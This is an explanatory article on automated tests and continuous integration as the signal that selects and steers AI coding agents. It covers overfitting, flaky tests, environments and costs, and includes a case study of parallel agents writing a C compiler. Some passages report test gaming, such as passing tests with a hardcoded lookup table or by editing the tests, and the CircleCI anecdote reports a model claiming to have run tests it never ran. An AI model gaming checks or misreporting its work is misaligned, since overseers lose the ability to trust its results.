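# Automated tests and continuous integration as the selection signal for AI coding agents

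## What do tests decide when an AI agent writes code?

An automated test is a small program that runs part of a larger program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Programmers have written such tests for decades, mainly to catch their own mistakes before users do. AI systems can write many versions of a program in the time a person needs to read one, and people increasingly also use test results to choose which version to keep.

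A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI are widely used examples. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison defines agents in general, "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and adds that a coding agent needs a tool that executes code. Without one, he argues, whatever the model writes is of limited value. When an agent fixes a bug, the loop usually has four steps, which *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists as inspecting the code, proposing a patch (a set of edits to a program's files), running tests and revising.

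### The terms

A test suite is a set of automated checks run on a program, each of which passes or fails. Every check needs an expected result, and the source of that result is called the test oracle. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual oracles: an assertion already in the code base, a new test of the requirement, a reference version of the program whose output is taken as correct, or a human reviewer. The oracle can be wrong. The paper points out that running a thousand more inputs samples more of the program's behaviour but does not verify the expected answers. A test can also execute a line of code without checking what the line does, so a suite that reaches every line may still leave much of the program's behaviour unchecked.

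A build turns source files into a program a computer can run, typically by compiling them and fetching the libraries they depend on. It can fail before any test starts. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that builds the program and runs its checks on every proposed change, usually before anyone may merge it into the shared code. Much of its purpose is to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

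Bug fixes need two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the buggy program and must pass after the fix, which checks that the fix addresses the reported problem. A pass-to-pass test already passes and must still pass after the fix, which guards against regressions. SWE-bench, a common benchmark in research on coding agents, takes real bug reports from open-source projects, applies the agent's patch in a clean copy of the project and runs tests specific to that bug. Wu and colleagues want evaluators to report the two results separately, because a patch can fix the reported bug and break something else.

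What the agent can learn about the tests while it works also matters. Visible tests are those whose content or results the agent can use. Held-out tests check the same requirements, but they run only on the finished work, and the agent sees neither their content nor their results. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, a test whose text is hidden still counts as visible if its pass or fail result guides the choice of a patch. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a 2015 paper by Smith, Barr and colleagues, showed why with an introductory programming course. A server told students only how many tests ran and how many passed, and they could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline. Their programs still came to fit those tests and often failed an independent set.

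### Four points at which a test result selects

The most familiar use of tests is inside the agent's own loop, where the agent edits, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, tells users to supply a check that returns a pass or a fail, because otherwise the agent stops when the work looks done. The check can range from a line in the prompt to a script that blocks the agent from finishing until the check passes, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. Tests can also guide the work before the first edit. In *First run the tests*, Willison starts each session on an existing project by telling the agent to run them. The agent then has to find out how to run them, gets a rough idea of the project's size from the number of tests, and tends to test its own changes later.

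Agents run tests often, but it is unclear how much this improves their code. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task across 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench. They then tested agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks with and without the ability to run the project's code. Claude Code, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 63% of the bugs when it could not run the code and 64% when it could run it freely. Across the two commercial agents in the experiment, the gap was 1.25 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. More than half of these agents' cases ended after a single edit, so there were few revisions for test results to guide. Stronger models have appeared since the experiment. Test feedback may well matter more on longer jobs, where a first draft rarely works.

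An agent can also attempt the same bug ten times and produce ten patches, but a developer will apply only one. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of the benchmark, the best single system fixed 396 bugs, while all the systems together fixed 443. Gaining the other 47 requires a way to choose among the patches, and one common way is to have the models write tests as well. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest rule, in which the model writes N candidate programs and M tests for each, every candidate runs against all N × M tests, and the one that passes the most tests wins.

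*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a repair system that selects patches more carefully. It runs the tests from each run on the patches from every run, and it uses only test suites that contain both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. On 304 of 495 tasks, the tests narrowed the candidates but left at least two different patches tied for the best score, and the system chose the shortest.

Continuous integration tests a change that its author, human or machine, considers finished, and blocks it if the checks fail. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that the agent own the proposed change, a separate controller run it in an isolated environment, and a release controller move it onward only after an acceptable result. The result applies only to the exact version tested, so any later edit requires a new run. If the test environment breaks, the gate should hold the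 change back without recording the code as wrong. Jarmak also warns that a test runner that finds no tests may finish with exit status zero, which signals success, and a gate that checks only the exit status will let the change through.

Developers also use test results to train language models. The model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program runs the tests on each result. The outcome becomes a reward that makes similar attempts more or less likely in future. Tests used in training therefore select for habits, which the model carries into projects those tests never covered.

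### Exact and loose selection

The phrase "selection pressure", from evolutionary biology, fits some of these cases better than others. It applies exactly where something produces variants and a filter keeps some of them. GenProg, a repair tool from before the era of language models, made random edits to a buggy program, scored each variant by a weighted count of the tests it passed, and sampled variants for the next round according to those scores. The phrase applies just as exactly to picking one patch out of ten and to a CI gate. Training comes close, since attempts compete on reward, but it changes the model's tendencies rather than keeping particular attempts.

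Tests have less control over the result when an agent uses them to revise code than when they filter candidates. The agent usually has one draft and uses the failure message to decide what to edit next. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that changes a parser, a program that splits text into fields, because it has concluded that the parser should discard empty ones. Rereading the bug report may only reinforce that conclusion, but a failing test that requires an empty field to keep its position gives the agent a counterexample, and it can revise that one assumption. In an example from *ExecCritic* (2026), the test output pointed to an empty list that the patch did not handle, and this guided the next edit. The agent in *ExecCritic* may even submit a patch that fails the test if it judges the test incomplete, too specific or wrong, whereas a filter would reject that patch.

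Filtering programs by test results therefore leads to different errors than letting an agent read the failure message. A filter can't distinguish between programs with the same test results, so a bad one is more likely to get through as more variants are generated. An agent that reads the message uses its understanding of the task in the next edit and may repair the general fault behind the failure. But it may also write code for that test alone, since that is sometimes the quickest way to make it pass. If the test's expected value is wrong, Jarmak notes, successive revisions can drift away from correct behaviour while appearing to converge.

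### A median function

Suppose an agent submits four versions of a function called median. The function must take a list of numbers and return the middle value in order of size, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of values. The agent can see two tests, which require that [3, 1, 2] give 2 and [5] give 5. A held-out test, which the agent can't see, requires that [1, 2, 3, 4] give 2.5.

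| Version | [3, 1, 2] | [5] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | Passes the visible tests? | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sorts the list, returns the middle value, averages the two middle ones if the count is even | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B. Sorts the list and always returns the single element at the middle position | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes | No |
| C. Looks the input up in a table with two entries | 2 | 5 | error | Yes | No |
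| D. Computes the same values as A but returns them all as decimals | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Only if the tests compare numbers and not text | Yes |

Version B is a false acceptance, meaning wrong code that passes the tests. It makes an ordinary mistake that the tests miss because both visible lists have an odd number of values, so no test checks the requirement for lists with an even number. Version B also shows overfitting to tests, where code passes the tests used to select it but fails other tests of the same requirements. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) identifies the incompleteness of the tests that guide the search as the essential cause of overfitting. The two terms largely overlap, but a false acceptance can go unnoticed for years, whereas overfitting is revealed when someone runs tests that were not used for selection.

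Version C is wrong on both counts. It is also a case of test exploitation, which means passing the test without attempting the task, because it contains no attempt to compute a median. Altering the test would be another form of exploitation. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, part of a course for users, therefore advises committing the test to the project's history before the fix begins and blocking the agent from editing test files while it works.

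C is worse code than B, but B is harder to catch. Almost any other list exposes C's lookup table. B handles every list of odd length correctly, including [7, 9, 8], and fails only on a list of even length with two different middle values. Passing the tests doesn't show which of the two the agent wrote, so somebody has to read the code.

Tests can falsely reject version D, that is, fail it even though it is correct. A test that compares printed text treats "2.0" and "2" as different, although the numbers are equal, so it fails a function that computes every median correctly. If the task had required whole numbers to be printed without a decimal point, the same test would have caught a real fault. Something similar happens on real benchmarks. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, which found that 10% of the bug reports lacked information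 that a solver needed, including required names and exact strings.

Tests make both kinds of error outside toy examples. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports 589 verified cases of buggy code that official suites had accepted, among 20,375 audited submissions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models each wrote test suites from a specification alone. The suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong programs, depending on the model, and accepted the correct human-written program only 30% to 56% of the time. The 13% to 84% range is rough because it is based on between 7 and 20 code repositories per model. Still, a suite of that quality could easily reject version A and accept version B.

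In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the repair tool GenProg made a student's program worse while raising its test score. The assignment was to write a C program that finds the median of three integers. The student's unfinished version passed five of the six tests in a suite built to exercise every branch of a reference solution. GenProg used that suite to repair the program, and one of its patches passed all six tests but gave 8 instead of 6 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. On seven further tests written by the instructor, the student's original failed one and the patched version failed two. Many of the six inputs used for the repair contained repeated numbers, such as 0, 0 and 1, and on those inputs a faulty check for equal values happened to give the right answer.

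### Passing and being correct

A program passes when it agrees with the checks that ran, but it is correct only if it meets the requirement for every input the requirement covers. Researchers in automated repair call a patch "plausible" if a given test suite accepts it, whether or not it is correct. According to Wu and colleagues, whether we can infer that a plausible patch is correct depends on which behaviours the suite covers, whether its expected results are valid, and the environment in which it ran. Version B passes because the suite's coverage is poor, and Version D fails because an expected result is stricter than the requirement.

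More tests help only by ruling out programs. Wu and colleagues observe that, for a fixed set of candidates, a larger suite can only shrink the set of accepted programs or leave it unchanged. All four versions of median pass the two visible tests when outputs are compared as numbers. Adding a test on [1, 2, 3, 4] leaves only A and D. Adding a comparison of printed text leaves only A, though D is just as good. Whether a newly rejected program should have been rejected depends on the oracle behind the new test. Jarmak accordingly treats a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness, which more tests can refute but cannot certify for every valid input.

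*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) goes further, arguing that without a full specification a test suite can only be a partial oracle, so overfitting is inherent in the problem and not merely a result of careless tests. That seems right as a statement of limits, but it leaves open how small the gap between passing the tests and being correct can become in practice. Full specifications are also rarer than they look. The requirement for median above seems complete, but it does not mention the empty list, which has no middle value. A version that returns zero for an empty list and a version that stops with an error both comply.

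Reviewers of real patches also have trouble deciding whether a patch is correct. In one audit that Wu and colleagues re-examine, the auditors inspected 77 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix on some generated input. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

An agent's report that its tests pass doesn't guarantee that its code is correct. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed attempts had passed the agent's own checks before failing the official ones. Wu and colleagues note that this can happen when an agent misreads a bug report and puts the same misreading into both the patch and the test, so the patch passes.

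## What makes a test suite cheap and repeatable enough to steer an agent?

A developer who runs the tests a few times a day can tolerate a slow suite and an occasional false alarm. An agent may run them after every edit, and a company training a model may run them on tens of thousands of attempts. At that volume, the tests need to run quickly and use little compute. They also need to be repeatable, so that the same code gets the same result every time.

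A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon et al., 2026) gives an example from the Java library Apache Commons Collections. The test saves an empty settings file in two ways and checks that the outputs are identical. Each output includes the current time to the nearest second, so the test passes if both saves happen within the same second and otherwise fails, even though nothing is wrong with the library.

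A developer who knows this test will probably rerun it, but an agent may blame its latest edit. In *Your CI Pipeline Wasn't Built for This*, Danjou describes watching Claude Code do this. The agent hit a flaky test, added an error handler the code didn't need, then hit a different flaky test on the next run and tried to fix that too. After four rounds, two regressions and forty minutes of computing, Danjou stopped the session and reran the checks himself, and they passed. This is an anecdote from a vendor, since Danjou works at Mergify, which sells CI tools that address this problem. There seem to be no controlled studies of how often flaky failures mislead agents.

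### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a suite has 2,000 tests, the program is correct, and each test independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing spuriously on each run. The whole suite then passes with probability (1,999/2,000)^2,000, or about 37%, so almost two runs in three include a spurious failure. For 99% of runs to pass, each test could fail only about once in 199,000 runs.

Real flaky tests are less independent than this. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studied 810 of them and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 tests above fell into clusters of that size, and the tests in each cluster always failed together. Even with this strongest possible clustering, a correct program would pass every test in only about 74% of runs, and the rest would raise false alarms.

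False alarms also make up a larger share of failures as the code improves. Danjou says that roughly 90% of CI failures on Mergify's main branch, where the code has already passed its checks, are transient. On branches with newly proposed changes, flaky tests account for about 15% of failures. These are the company's own figures, but the pattern is expected, because any failure is a false alarm once the code is correct. The same pattern applies to an agent near the end of a task.

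The best recent figures for ordinary projects come from *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026), which covers nearly 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Apart from builds that ran again only because a maintainer first had to approve them, developers reran 52,610, and 67.73% of those gave a different result on the same code. These flaky builds are only 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher, since flakiness shows only when somebody reruns a build. Flaky tests caused 65% of the flaky failures, network trouble 16%, and missing or unreachable libraries 6%.

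Large companies reported problems with flaky tests years before coding agents existed. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an older figure that Google spent 2% to 16% of its computing resources rerunning flaky tests, and an estimate that investigating flaky failures cost Microsoft about $7.2 million for one product.

Agents may be adding to the problem of flakiness through the tests they write. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) automatically scanned tests for code patterns that often cause flakiness, and flagged agent-written tests at an average rate of 0.435, against 0.301 for human-written ones. The agents' tests relied more on random values and on reading and writing files. A flagged test isn't necessarily flaky, so the comparison is only suggestive.

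### Finding the flaky tests

People who prepare tasks for agents usually look for flaky tests by running the tests several times. The benchmark *SWE-Milestone* (2026) runs each suite three times and excludes any test whose result changes. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar three-run check to SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and excluded 6.8% of the candidates. *CodeMidas* (2026) uses six fresh containers for each training task. The tests must fail in the two containers that hold the starting code and pass in the four that hold the reference solution.

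Such checks remove the tests that fail often. A test that fails once in 2,000 runs has a 0.15% chance of failing during three runs, so a three-run check would catch about three of the 2,000 tests in the example. Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), a study of the Qiskit Terra library, used 10,000 executions and cautions that even this many may not find every rare case.

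A record of past flakiness doesn't reliably predict whether a test will flake when rerun, either. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that earlier work had labelled flaky, aiming for 100 runs of each, and only 45.3% flaked again. This may be partly because the study ran each test alone. Some tests fail only because of what other tests in the suite leave behind, so rerunning them alone can't reproduce the failure.

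With well-prepared tasks, though, very little flakiness may remain. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reran 1,929 recorded evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and uses test results to choose among the versions. Each evaluation ran three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two evaluations gave unstable results, both on the same task, and the choice of best version didn't change. That choice wasn't close, because the winner led by 13 tasks. The tasks also came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened. The result is still good evidence that engineers can reduce flakiness to a very low level, at least for bug fixes in Python libraries.

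### The price of retries

Developers commonly respond to a flaky failure by rerunning the test and accepting a pass. This works well when the program is correct, but it can also accept a program with an intermittent bug. Suppose an agent introduces a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two parts of a program reaches shared data first, and it makes one test fail in half of all runs. If the test has to pass only once in three tries, the bug is caught only when all three tries fail. The probability of that is 12.5%, so the bug gets through 87.5% of the time.

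The table compares four rules. The middle column uses the suite of 2,000 independent tests from above.

| Rule | Chance that a correct program is accepted | Chance that the race condition gets past its test |
|---|---|---|
| One run, which must be clean | 37% | 50% |
| Up to three full runs, one of which must be clean | 75% | 87.5% |
| Up to three tries for each test that fails | Almost 100% | 87.5% |
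| Three full runs, all clean | 5% | 12.5% |

No number of retries solves this, because the rule treats a flaky test and an intermittent bug alike. Rerunning the failing test on the old code as well helps. If it sometimes fails there too, the new change probably didn't cause the failure. Danjou wants CI services to report whether a test has failed at random before and whether the failure is related to the change, so that each agent doesn't have to find out.

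Repeated test failures don't prove that there is a real bug. Ge and Zhang found that 10,406 of the flaky builds in their data needed more than one rerun before the result changed. They also inspected 50 jobs that had failed ten automatic reruns in a row and judged four flaky.

Agents can repair flaky tests, with some supervision. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a repair tool that uses language models, fixed 194 flaky tests, taking an average of 33 minutes each. In the talk *AI Works, Pull Requests Don’t*, Webster, an engineer at the CI vendor CircleCI, describes an early attempt in which the model claimed to have run tests that it had not run. The company then used the customer's own CI pipeline to check each repair. That shows whether the repair broke anything else, but one passing run is very weak evidence that a rare failure is gone.

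### A fixed environment

A test result depends on the operating system, the language version, the installed libraries and the available memory as well as on the code. Developers control most of this with a container, a package that includes a program and the system files and tools it needs. They also pin dependencies, which means recording the exact version of every library the program uses. Without pinning, an agent could spend its session adapting correct code to a new library release. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) varied the operating system, the browser and the version of Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and identified 28 tests that failed because of such a change.

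Getting a project to run in a container can be the hard part. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. SWE-CI, a benchmark of long-term maintenance, excluded candidate projects that would not run. Rebuilding a container from the same recipe can also change results. When Ding and colleagues repeated their evaluations with rebuilt containers, 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts changed, for reasons they could not isolate. Within the original setup, two evaluations were unstable.

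Memory limits also affect test results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, on a system that killed a container as soon as it exceeded its listed resources. Removing the limit cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5% and raised the same model's score by 6 percentage points. An agent whose test run is killed this way sees a crash and may look for the cause in its own code.

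Not all of the extra points came from removing noise. Raising the limit to three times the listed amount cut the errors to 2.1% but did not significantly change the score. Above that level, agents began to succeed with memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large libraries. Anthropic therefore recommends that each task specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system kills the container.

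The network is the other large source of variation. A test that downloads something can fail because of a timeout, and an agent may respond by rewriting the download code. To prevent this, Li and colleagues kept a fixed local copy of the package server and replayed recorded web responses. Cutting off the network completely also stops an agent from downloading the published fix, but the container must then include everything that any correct solution might need.

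Ding and colleagues tested whether running offline causes previously accepted patches to be rejected. The offline setting of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, rejected none of 59 such patches in the Go language, although with so few patches the true rejection rate could be as high as 4.95%. In a preliminary stage, they had picked 11 tasks whose reference solution changes the version of a library, and built an offline store of the libraries those solutions used. Every reference solution passed. Of 15 other accepted patches, 6 failed because the store lacked the library versions they needed, and all 6 passed once the researchers added those versions. The tasks were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an environment can give perfectly repeatable results that are wrong every time. In training, a model would lose its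 reward for a correct fix because it had chosen a different library version from the human developer.

### Time, randomness and test order

Even in a fixed container, a program can read the clock, draw random numbers or go through a collection in no particular order. Developers control these by giving the test a fake clock, starting the random number generator from a fixed seed, and running the tests in a fixed order. An agent needs this control mostly for debugging. If a test fails in one run out of ten, and the agent edits the code and then sees a pass, the test had a 90% chance of passing without the edit.

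Rafi and colleagues describe Java tests that assume a certain order for the entries in a HashMap, a lookup table whose order the language doesn't guarantee. Such a test may pass for years, then fail when a new version of Java stores the table differently. The NonDex tool finds these tests by shuffling the order wherever the specification allows it.

Tests can also interfere with one another. The result of an order-dependent test depends on which tests ran earlier, often because one of them changed a value that both use. Agents tend to run a single test while debugging and the full suite afterwards, so a test can pass alone and fail in the full suite, or the reverse, without giving the agent any reason to suspect the order. Rafi and colleagues also describe tests that pass on the first run and fail on the second in the same process, because they leave something behind. An agent that keeps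 one process open for speed will see this failure, but a person who starts a fresh process for every run may never see it.

Giving each test its own temporary files, database and network port, and deleting them afterwards, keeps tests from interfering with each other. Running tests in a fixed order makes results repeatable but leaves any interference hidden. It makes sense to keep one order during the agent's session and shuffle the tests in occasional separate runs, recording each order so that anyone can repeat a failure.

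### Caching and parallel runs

The conditions so far make results repeatable. The next ones make them fast, and some of them put repeatability at risk again.

A cache stores finished work, such as compiled files or downloaded libraries, so that the next build can reuse it. Without one, an agent may wait for a full build after every edit, even if it changed only one line. But if the cache is faulty, the agent may be testing old code. For example, if the build reuses a compiled file from before a bug fix, the test fails again and the agent may abandon a correct solution. To prevent this, the system has to discard a stored result whenever anything it depends on changes. Ge and Zhang examined 25 flaky compilation failures by hand and traced nine to corrupted or outdated caches and seven to the network.

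Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but makes them compete for memory and anything else they share. Ge and Zhang examined 15 flaky crashes and found that eight happened because the machine ran out of memory when several tasks reached peak memory use at once. The problem also appears between machines. In OpenStack, a collection of several hundred connected projects for running cloud services, Xiao and colleagues studied tests that were flaky in some projects and stable in others. They found race conditions in the CI process in 89% of these cases.

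Several agents may work on the same project at once, which increases the number of parallel test runs. Each agent needs its own copy of the files and its own database, or one agent's half-finished change will break another's tests.

### Running fewer tests

Most changes affect a small part of a program, so most tests provide no new information about them. Test impact analysis records which parts of the source code each test executes and, after a change, runs only the tests that execute the changed parts. Webster reports that CircleCI tried this on its own web interface, which had about 7,500 tests. The full suite took four minutes on ten machines in parallel, while the affected tests took one and a half minutes on one machine, or about 27 times less machine time. This is a vendor's figure for one project, but at that speed an agent can run the affected tests during a session on a laptop.

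The method relies on a complete recorded map. A change to a settings file, a database table or an outside service may affect tests that never execute the changed lines. An agent that sees only the selected tests will treat its change as safe even if it breaks one of the others, so somebody still has to run the full suite before merging.

Running a random sample of tests is cruder but needs no map. If a regression breaks one test, a random 10% of the suite catches it 10% of the time. If it breaks twenty, the sample catches it about 88% of the time, because the chance of missing all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Sampling therefore finds large breakages quickly but often misses small ones. It also reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, a correct program passes a sample of 200 tests about 90% of the time, but passes all 2,000 only 37% of the time.

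Drawing a new sample for each run makes a regression more likely to be caught eventually. Over ten runs, a regression that breaks one test shows up at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, about 65%. But a failure can then disappear because the failing test is no longer in the sample, and the agent may conclude that its last edit worked. Keeping the same sample throughout a task avoids this confusion but misses the same regressions every time. An experiment in which parallel agents wrote a C compiler used a fast test mode with a fixed sample. Different agents can be given different samples so that together they cover more of the suite.

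### Output that an agent can act on

An agent's language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so ten thousand lines of test log may push the task description or the relevant error out of the context window. Useful output includes the name of the failing test, the expected and actual values, and the location in the code, with the full log saved to a file that the agent can search.

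Some developers also write error messages for agents. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes how a programmer added instructions to a linter's messages, explaining a rule's purpose and when the agent might make an exception. The agent often raised the limit on function complexity instead of simplifying the function, and the programmer later noticed that this rule was the one without added instructions. This is one person's experience with one project, but it suggests that the wording of an error message affects what the agent does next. The programmer also warns that too many messages could lead an agent to rewrite code needlessly.

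The programmer ran these checks twice, first during the agent's session for quick feedback and again in CI on a clean machine. The CI run catches anything that worked only because of state left over from earlier work on the agent's machine.

### What all this testing costs

*The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes agents that continually propose and merge changes to two software systems, reports CI costs of $50 to $100 a month. The agents merged more than 600 changes a month, so CI cost between 8 and 17 cents per merged change. The subscription for the main coding agent cost more than CI did. These figures are self-reported and come from a single project, and a larger test suite could cost many times as much.

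Delay may be a bigger problem than money. Danjou points out that a team that goes from five proposed changes a day to thirty will run its full suite six times as often. Webster simulated a company that can process changes twice as fast as its developers write them, and concluded that delays became practically infinite once AI raised output by 75%. That looks overstated, because in the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and one server, the average wait would grow sevenfold at that point and become infinite only when output doubled. A sevenfold wait would still cancel much of the time agents save.

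Few studies have directly measured the extra load from agents. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) found that projects with more changes from agents had lower CI success rates, though the correlation was weak (−0.34). The failures may reflect worse code, flakier tests or harder projects. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) suggests that projects waste computing time testing conflicting changes from agents that can never all merge, but the study did not measure the waste.

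In training, running the tests may take less time than setting up the environments they run in. Li and colleagues timed a batch of 64 attempts under an ordinary training method. Generating the attempts took 78 seconds and running the tests took 9.4. These timings left out container start-up, queueing and retries, and the full training run took more than twice as long as they would suggest. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of running agents' code and found that start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110. For a million attempts of 150 steps each, they project that total machine time would differ by a factor of only 1.8, because a slow start matters less in a long session. Graviet, Pešut and their colleagues all work at Daytona, which sells such infrastructure.

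### Software that is hard to test this way

A library that converts one text format into another meets these conditions easily because it needs no network and the same input gives the same output. Software that depends on people, other machines or the physical world is harder to test this way.

End-to-end tests of user interfaces often drive the whole application as a user would, clicking buttons and waiting for pages to load. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests of this kind. Using the test code and the CI log, the researchers could find a cause for only 36. In three cases the paper describes, the causes were a slow price feed, an unavailable website and an undefined network port, none of which appears in the test code. An agent that reads only the code and the failure message would struggle with the same cases.

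Distributed systems, which run on many machines at once, are inherently prone to timing problems. The most frequent flaky test in Xiao and colleagues' OpenStack data, which checks that a virtual machine keeps its storage attached while in rescue mode, flaked 201 times and affected 16 projects. Developers suspected a change in Libvirt, a separate tool for managing virtual machines. If they were right, no edit to the project under test would have fixed it. Hardware also limits testing, because running a thousand tests of a circuit board at once takes a thousand boards, and boards heat up and wear out.

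Developers get around these problems by replacing a live service with recorded replies, a device with a simulator, or a real clock with a fake one. Each substitute leaves out some of the behaviour that causes trouble in use. A fake clock that always shows noon will never reveal a fault that appears at midnight, and recorded replies stay the same after the real service changes its format. The more an agent relies on a substitute, the more its code may depend on that substitute's quirks.

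Making a test repeatable can also mean checking less. A test in Apache Commons Collections compared two outputs and failed when the clock ticked over. The developers fixed it by comparing only the first line of the outputs and the number of lines, so the test would now pass even if one output contained the wrong date.

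## How far have agents got with tests as the main judge?

A compiler is much easier to test than a circuit board or a cloud service, because it reads text and writes a file that anyone can run to see whether it works. Two large projects show what agents can do with software of this kind. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how sixteen agents wrote a compiler from scratch. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how agents took eleven days to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so both accounts are by Anthropic employees writing about Anthropic's models. However, the code from both projects is public, and outsiders have examined it.

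### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini wanted a C compiler, written in Rust, that could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). He ran the agents in a loop a few lines long, which starts a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, waits for the session to end and starts another, indefinitely. In the prompt, he told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, choose what to do next and keep going until the compiler is perfect.

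Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and released the claim. No coordinating agent handed out the work, though Carlini gave a few agents standing jobs such as removing duplicate code and writing documentation.

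Since nobody supervised the sessions, an agent had to learn from the tests whether it was making progress. Carlini says he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build and check open-source programs, and watched for the agents' mistakes so he could design tests to catch them. He warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

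The test program printed at most a few lines and wrote each error to its log files with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that a text search would find both. The agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so Carlini added the fast mode mentioned in the previous section, which gave each agent its own fixed sample of 1% or 10% of the tests.

Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini then built a CI pipeline with stricter rules to stop new changes from breaking working code. This may not have solved the problem completely, because he gives the same kind of breakage as a reason he couldn't remove the compiler's last limitations.

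### GCC as a reference

While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, and tried to get it to compile. This stopped working with the Linux kernel, because compiling the kernel is one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

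Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, the established open-source C compiler. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the script could give some of those files back to GCC and try again. If one file out of 1,000 triggered a bug, halving the set of possible files with each build would find it in about ten builds. Because the agents tested the new compiler on different files, they found different bugs and could work in parallel. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding these required a further search for pairs.

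### What the compiler could do

The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 at API prices, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and other large programs, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler isn't yet a replacement for GCC, and some projects still fail to build. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. The code the compiler generates is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. On x86, Linux needs some 16-bit code for an early stage of booting and limits that code to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that stage. The size limit is already a very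 clear test, which suggests that better tests would not have helped there.

Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program. Opus 4.6 was the first model whose compiler could. So a good score on established compiler tests was weak evidence that a compiler could handle real programs. A contributor to the newsgroup comp.compilers points out that the prompts presumably drew on those earlier attempts. The $20,000 excludes those attempts and Carlini's own time.

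### What outsiders found in it

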